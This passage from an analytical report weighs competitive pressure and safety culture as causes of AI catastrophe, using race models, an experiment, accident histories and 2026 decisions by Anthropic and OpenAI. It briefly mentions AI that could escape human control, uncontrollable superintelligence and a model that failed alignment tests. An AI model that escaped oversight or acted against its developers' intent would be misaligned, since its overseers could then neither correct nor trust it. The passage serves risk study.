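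The cyberattack plays the same role as the missing disk at Bhopal. A healthier society might recover from it, and one this fragile might collapse after some other shock. The gradual damage would usually count as a diffuse factor, since it builds up through many harms and depends on no particular trigger. But Hendrycks and Mazeika list vulnerabilities among their direct causes, and a society that cannot withstand a shock is vulnerable, so the damage could also count as a direct cause in their terms.

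Kasirzadeh also cites the 2022 paper as an example of work that separates existential risks from ordinary ones. The accumulative hypothesis rejects a sharp separation, because ordinary harms can add up to an existential one. Hendrycks and colleagues moved towards this view in 2023, when they wrote that ignoring ongoing harms could let society drift into danger.

The hypothesis is weakest in its claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. This supports the idea that a crisis could become global very quickly, but it gives much less reason to think that people could never rebuild, and the world did recover from most of the pandemic's disruption. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to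 model how such harms interact and find warning signs of a collapse.

### An invented example

Even if the line between direct causes and diffuse factors is blurred, risk has to be calculated differently when one cause affects many safeguards at once. Leveson points out that at Bhopal the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of action together. The same management decisions lay behind all four failures, but someone calculating the risk beforehand would probably have treated them as independent, multiplied their probabilities, and concluded that the combination was too unlikely to worry about.

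Rasmussen explains that when a system has several layers of protection, losing one has no visible effect, so people may not notice it. Pressure to save money can then gradually weaken all the layers together.

The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards, and a catastrophe happens only if all three fail. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.1 when competitive pressure is low and 0.5 when it is high. Pressure is high half the time, and the safeguards fail independently at a given level of pressure.

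- Under low pressure, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- Under high pressure, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.
- The overall risk is the average of these, 0.063.

An analyst who ignored pressure would see only that each safeguard fails 30% of the time on average. Multiplying 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 gives 0.027, less than half the true risk. The analyst would also miss that more than 99% of the risk comes from the periods of high pressure.

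The company could respond in several ways:

| Change | Risk under low pressure | Risk under high pressure | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Halve the first safeguard's failure rate | 0.0005 | 0.0625 | 0.0315 |
| Halve the time spent under high pressure | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| Halve the extra failures that pressure causes | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Remove the pressure entirely | 0.001 | Does not arise | 0.001 |

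Halving the time under high pressure reduces the risk by almost exactly as much as halving the first safeguard's failure rate. Removing the pressure entirely looks far better than improving one safeguard, but that comparison is unfair because it compares a complete solution with a partial one. A first safeguard that never failed would also bring the risk to zero.

The diffuse remedy does better when it makes the pressure less damaging. If it lowers the failure rate of each of the three safeguards under high pressure from 50% to 30%, the overall risk falls to 0.014. Whether this is the best use of money depends on its cost, which will probably be high if Rasmussen is right that campaigns for a better safety culture work only while they continue to counter the demand for efficiency. The company could then never stop paying for them.

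### If the safeguards do not work

The example also assumes that the safeguards are fairly reliable when nobody is rushing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject that assumption for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody knows how to make such a system pursue goals that are safe for people. If they are right, even a company with an excellent safety culture would cause a catastrophe by building superintelligence, because it would have no working method for making it safe.

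The same arithmetic supports this objection. If each safeguard fails with probability 0.9 regardless of the pressure, the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and removing the pressure does not reduce it. A technical advance that cut the first safeguard's failure rate to 0.1 would reduce the risk to 0.081.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this argument. They wrote in 2023 that social and technical measures can both address malicious use, races and organisational risks, but that the problem of controlling AI is inherent in the technology and needs proportionally more technical work. The benefit of a better culture therefore depends on how well the available safeguards work under good conditions, which nobody has been able to test on a superintelligence.

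However, 0.729 is the risk only if someone builds the system. If the chance of that were one in two, the overall risk would be about 0.36. Companies and governments decide whether to build it, and Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They therefore rely on institutions to prevent the catastrophe, even though they think no institution could now build such a system safely.

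Their objection is strongest against the hope that a good safety culture will protect a company that goes ahead anyway, and much weaker against laws and treaties that affect whether anyone goes ahead. A halt would not solve the technical problem, but it would give researchers more time to work on it. A single company could not provide that time by stopping if its rivals carried on.

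## Evidence on competitive pressure and safety culture

People who favour work on diffuse factors accept that nobody can directly test its effect on existential risk, because that would mean comparing the number of catastrophes in worlds with and without a better safety culture. They rely instead on factors that seem to have made other dangerous industries safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that it is "simplistic" to require researchers to show that all their work reduces risk directly.

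One objection is that almost any project could then count as safety work. For example, a faster chip makes safety experiments cheaper, and a popular chatbot gets voters interested in AI policy. If researchers don't have to show a direct effect and nobody can measure an indirect one, a useless project can be as easy to justify as a useful one.

Some evidence could still show whether competitive pressure and poor safety culture are real risk factors or just convenient explanations. Researchers can study smaller outcomes, such as how long a company tests a model before release or how often managers overrule the safety team. They should measure pressure and culture before they know the outcome, because anyone investigating a disaster tends to find a poor safety culture behind it. They also need cases where these factors were present and nothing went wrong. Finally, they should say in advance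 what result would count against their hypothesis. Otherwise they can treat a company that cuts corners as proof that competition is harmful and dismiss one that delays a release as an exception.

### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal argument about competition. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

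A team that adds 0.1 to its safety level therefore takes 0.1 off its score. A team minds losing more when its enmity towards the others, *e*, is higher. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one hypothetical case, two teams with µ = 1 and full enmity start at the same safety level *s*, and neither knows its own capability or the other's.

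1. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε.
2. Winning is worth *s* to that team and losing is worth nothing, so it gains ε × *s*.
3. It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε × ½.
4. The gain and the cost are equal when *s* = ½. Neither team then wants to change, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

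The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for other cases with µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, and when two teams know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity eliminates it. More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities increases the risk. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to make the second team give up, so it can be careful when it is far ahead but takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead.

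The model assumes that cutting safety helps a team win, so its results are not evidence that competition makes real companies less safe. It also leaves out regulators, customers who avoid unsafe products, and small accidents that might frighten everyone into slowing down. It is useful because it makes the testable prediction that developers will be most careless when the race is close.

Newer models show that competing firms may hold back instead of racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. When the danger is moderate, the model has one equilibrium in which both firms race and another in which both hold back. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety, a more dangerous technology and more patient firms all favour holding back. But the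 racing equilibrium can persist even when safety research advances almost as fast as the maximum speed of AI development.

The models also give different results on secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to show restraint together. Armstrong and his co-authors had found that secrecy reduces the danger. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level once, whereas firms that have agreed to go slowly need to see whether the other is complying. A regulator deciding whether to make companies publish their capabilities would need to know which situation it faced.

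### Evidence from an experiment, a simulation and an aircraft

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

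Fernández Domingos and Han's main predictions failed. Players made about as many unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The most robust result was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so.

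The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Players whose last choice was safe were less likely to take a risk when they were ahead, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also included the player's first choice (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Since this was one of several patterns examined after the main predictions failed, another experiment would need to confirm it.

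The experiment also had no comparison group that played without a race. Because every pair competed under the same rules, the results can show how people respond to a rival but not whether competition makes them more reckless than they would be alone. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

The race model's central assumption, that cutting safety saves time, may also be wrong in some projects. Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's programme to return people to the Moon and go on to Mars, from Congress down to the engineers. In the simulation, attempts to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers had to redo so much work. Emphasising safety early improved both the schedule and the budget, which surprised the managers.

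This is also a model result, and it depends on how much rework the modellers expected rushing to cause. If AI development worked the same way, much of the harm from competitive pressure would come from a mistake, and showing managers the figures might reduce it. That seems plausible for a badly planned training run that a company has to repeat, but less so for the last weeks of testing before a release, because a company that skips them does release its model sooner.

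Researchers mostly rely on histories of disasters for evidence from real cases. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and two fatal crashes followed.

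The Boeing history is good evidence that commercial pressure can contribute to deaths. It does not show how often this happens, because case studies of disasters leave out companies that faced similar pressure and had no accident. Research on high reliability organisations had the reverse problem of covering only successes.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, tied its safeguards to its models' capabilities. GovAI, an AI governance research group, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

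Anthropic explicitly cited competition as one reason for easing its AI safety restrictions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

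In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. It said that the old thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies had not settled whether the models were dangerous. It also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company could achieve some of the safeguards alone. A report by the research institute RAND had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

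It is therefore hard to say how much of the change competition caused. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought that a newspaper was oversimplifying, but not wrong, when it attributed the change to competitive pressure. A company's stated reasons also call for some caution, because blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting to wanting to keep growing.

The best clue is in an appendix to the new policy, where Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor near that level can make a strong case that its models are safe, and Anthropic does not yet match them. The first promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This condition closely resembles the race model, in which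 only a leader well ahead of the others can be careful without losing its lead.

Competition clearly shaped Anthropic's written policy, but this does not show that it made any model more dangerous. The policy states that the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed its rules because it expected that situation, and it may have kept most of the safeguards it would have used anyway.

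In November 2026, a much harsher public statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it warned could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it was joining the signatories, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the centre had led the effort. They counted more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

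The number and standing of the signatories show that many informed people distrust Anthropic, but they add little to the evidence on competition. Hendrycks had argued since 2022 that competitive pressure undermines safety, so his organisation's statement does not independently confirm that claim. The statement also accuses Anthropic of trying to "amass power", and a company with that motive might race even without serious rivals.

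OpenAI's behaviour is evidence to the contrary. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

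This is a counterexample to the claim that a company in a close race will always put speed first, but it is only weak evidence against the more modest claim that competition makes carelessness more likely. OpenAI might have tested its models for longer if it had no rivals, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had commercial reasons to hold back a model that might misbehave, since customers could leave and regulators could investigate.

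Competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top". Fear of regulation or shared concern about the technology could also explain why the others followed.

A better test would use many releases instead of a few famous decisions. Researchers could record how long each company tested each model, how many staff did the testing, and how close its nearest rival was at the time. If companies spent less time testing when rivals were closer, even for models with similar abilities, that would be much stronger evidence than a company's explanation of its own conduct. If they did not, that would count against the view that competition shortens testing.

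### Does a good safety culture prevent accidents?

The claim that safety culture matters most rests largely on the judgement of Leveson and other experts who have investigated accidents. Researchers have tested it more systematically in ordinary workplaces by asking employees about the "safety climate", roughly how seriously people around them take safety, and comparing the answers with accident records.

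The order of these measurements matters because an accident can change what employees think of their employer. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found a reliable link between safety climate and accidents only in studies that measured the climate first. A 2010 meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. Culture may well prevent some accidents, but a survey taken after an accident will probably make its effect look larger than it is.

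Those studies also mostly concern injuries common enough to count, such as falls and cuts. Wearing a helmet prevents head injuries but doesn't help anyone notice a flaw in a reactor's design. An AI company with careful staff could likewise prevent many ordinary failures and still misjudge a danger that nobody has seen before.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is meant to prevent a disaster closer to the kind this report covers. It focuses on keeping a submarine's hull watertight and on the systems needed to recover from flooding. Leveson and colleagues, who regard the programme as an astounding success, reported in 2009 that the navy had not lost a submarine to hull failure in the programme's 45 years, though it had lost submarines in other ways.

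They also warn against copying SUBSAFE elsewhere without significant changes. The navy does not have to make a profit or worry about a competitor putting it out of business, and a submarine that floods cannot carry out its mission, so safety seldom conflicts with the navy's other goals. This makes it hard to separate the two factors Hendrycks and Mazeika list, since SUBSAFE may have worked because of its culture, or the culture may have lasted because nobody was under pressure to abandon it.

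Measuring culture inside an AI company would be difficult even with the company's help. Anthropic has committed to let staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, to tell its board about the reports every quarter, and to pay for an outside review about once a year. But a rise in reports could mean that staff are breaking more rules or that they have become more willing to speak up. The outside review will check whether the company followed its main procedures, but the company could follow them even if its employees privately regarded them as a nuisance.

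Researchers could learn more by measuring how often a warning changes a decision, how long that takes, and whether the person who gave it is later promoted or pushed out. If companies that scored well on these measures went on to have fewer serious incidents, that would be some evidence that culture made the difference. Researchers would still have to account for the fact that companies under less pressure may find it easier to listen.

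### Whether to spread effort across many factors

Because there is so little evidence about which factors matter, some supporters of the systems view recommend working on many at once. They compare the field of AI safety to an investor with a portfolio of shares. An individual researcher may sensibly specialise in the most promising problem, but if everyone does and that problem turns out to be the wrong one, the whole field fails.

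They give the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Many early safety researchers concentrated on it because it seemed the most likely route to advanced AI, and few worked on other kinds of deep learning, which then advanced faster. Developers have since returned to reinforcement learning to train their leading models, so abandoning it completely would also have been a mistake.

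The comparison with investors is flawed, however. Investors diversify because they dislike large swings in their wealth and will accept a lower average return to avoid them. Someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe has no reason to make that tradeoff, because their aim is to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible. If putting every researcher on one problem does that best, the field should do so.

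Whether to split researchers between problems or concentrate them on one depends on how much work a problem needs before the work does any good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten researchers and two problems, one of which will cause a catastrophe unless someone solves it. There is a 60% chance that it is the first problem and a 40% chance that it is the second. If five researchers can solve either problem, splitting the group removes the risk, while putting all ten on the first leaves a 40% risk. If each problem needs all ten, splitting the group solves neither and makes catastrophe certain, so concentrating is better.

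Even people who reject the comparison with investors can therefore have reasons to diversify. The first few researchers on a neglected problem may achieve more than the hundredth on a popular one, people have different skills, and early work on several problems helps researchers learn which are worth pursuing. These reasons apply best to work that helps a little even when incomplete. For example, a company that becomes somewhat more willing to listen to warnings is probably somewhat safer, whereas a method for controlling superintelligence may be worth very little until it works.
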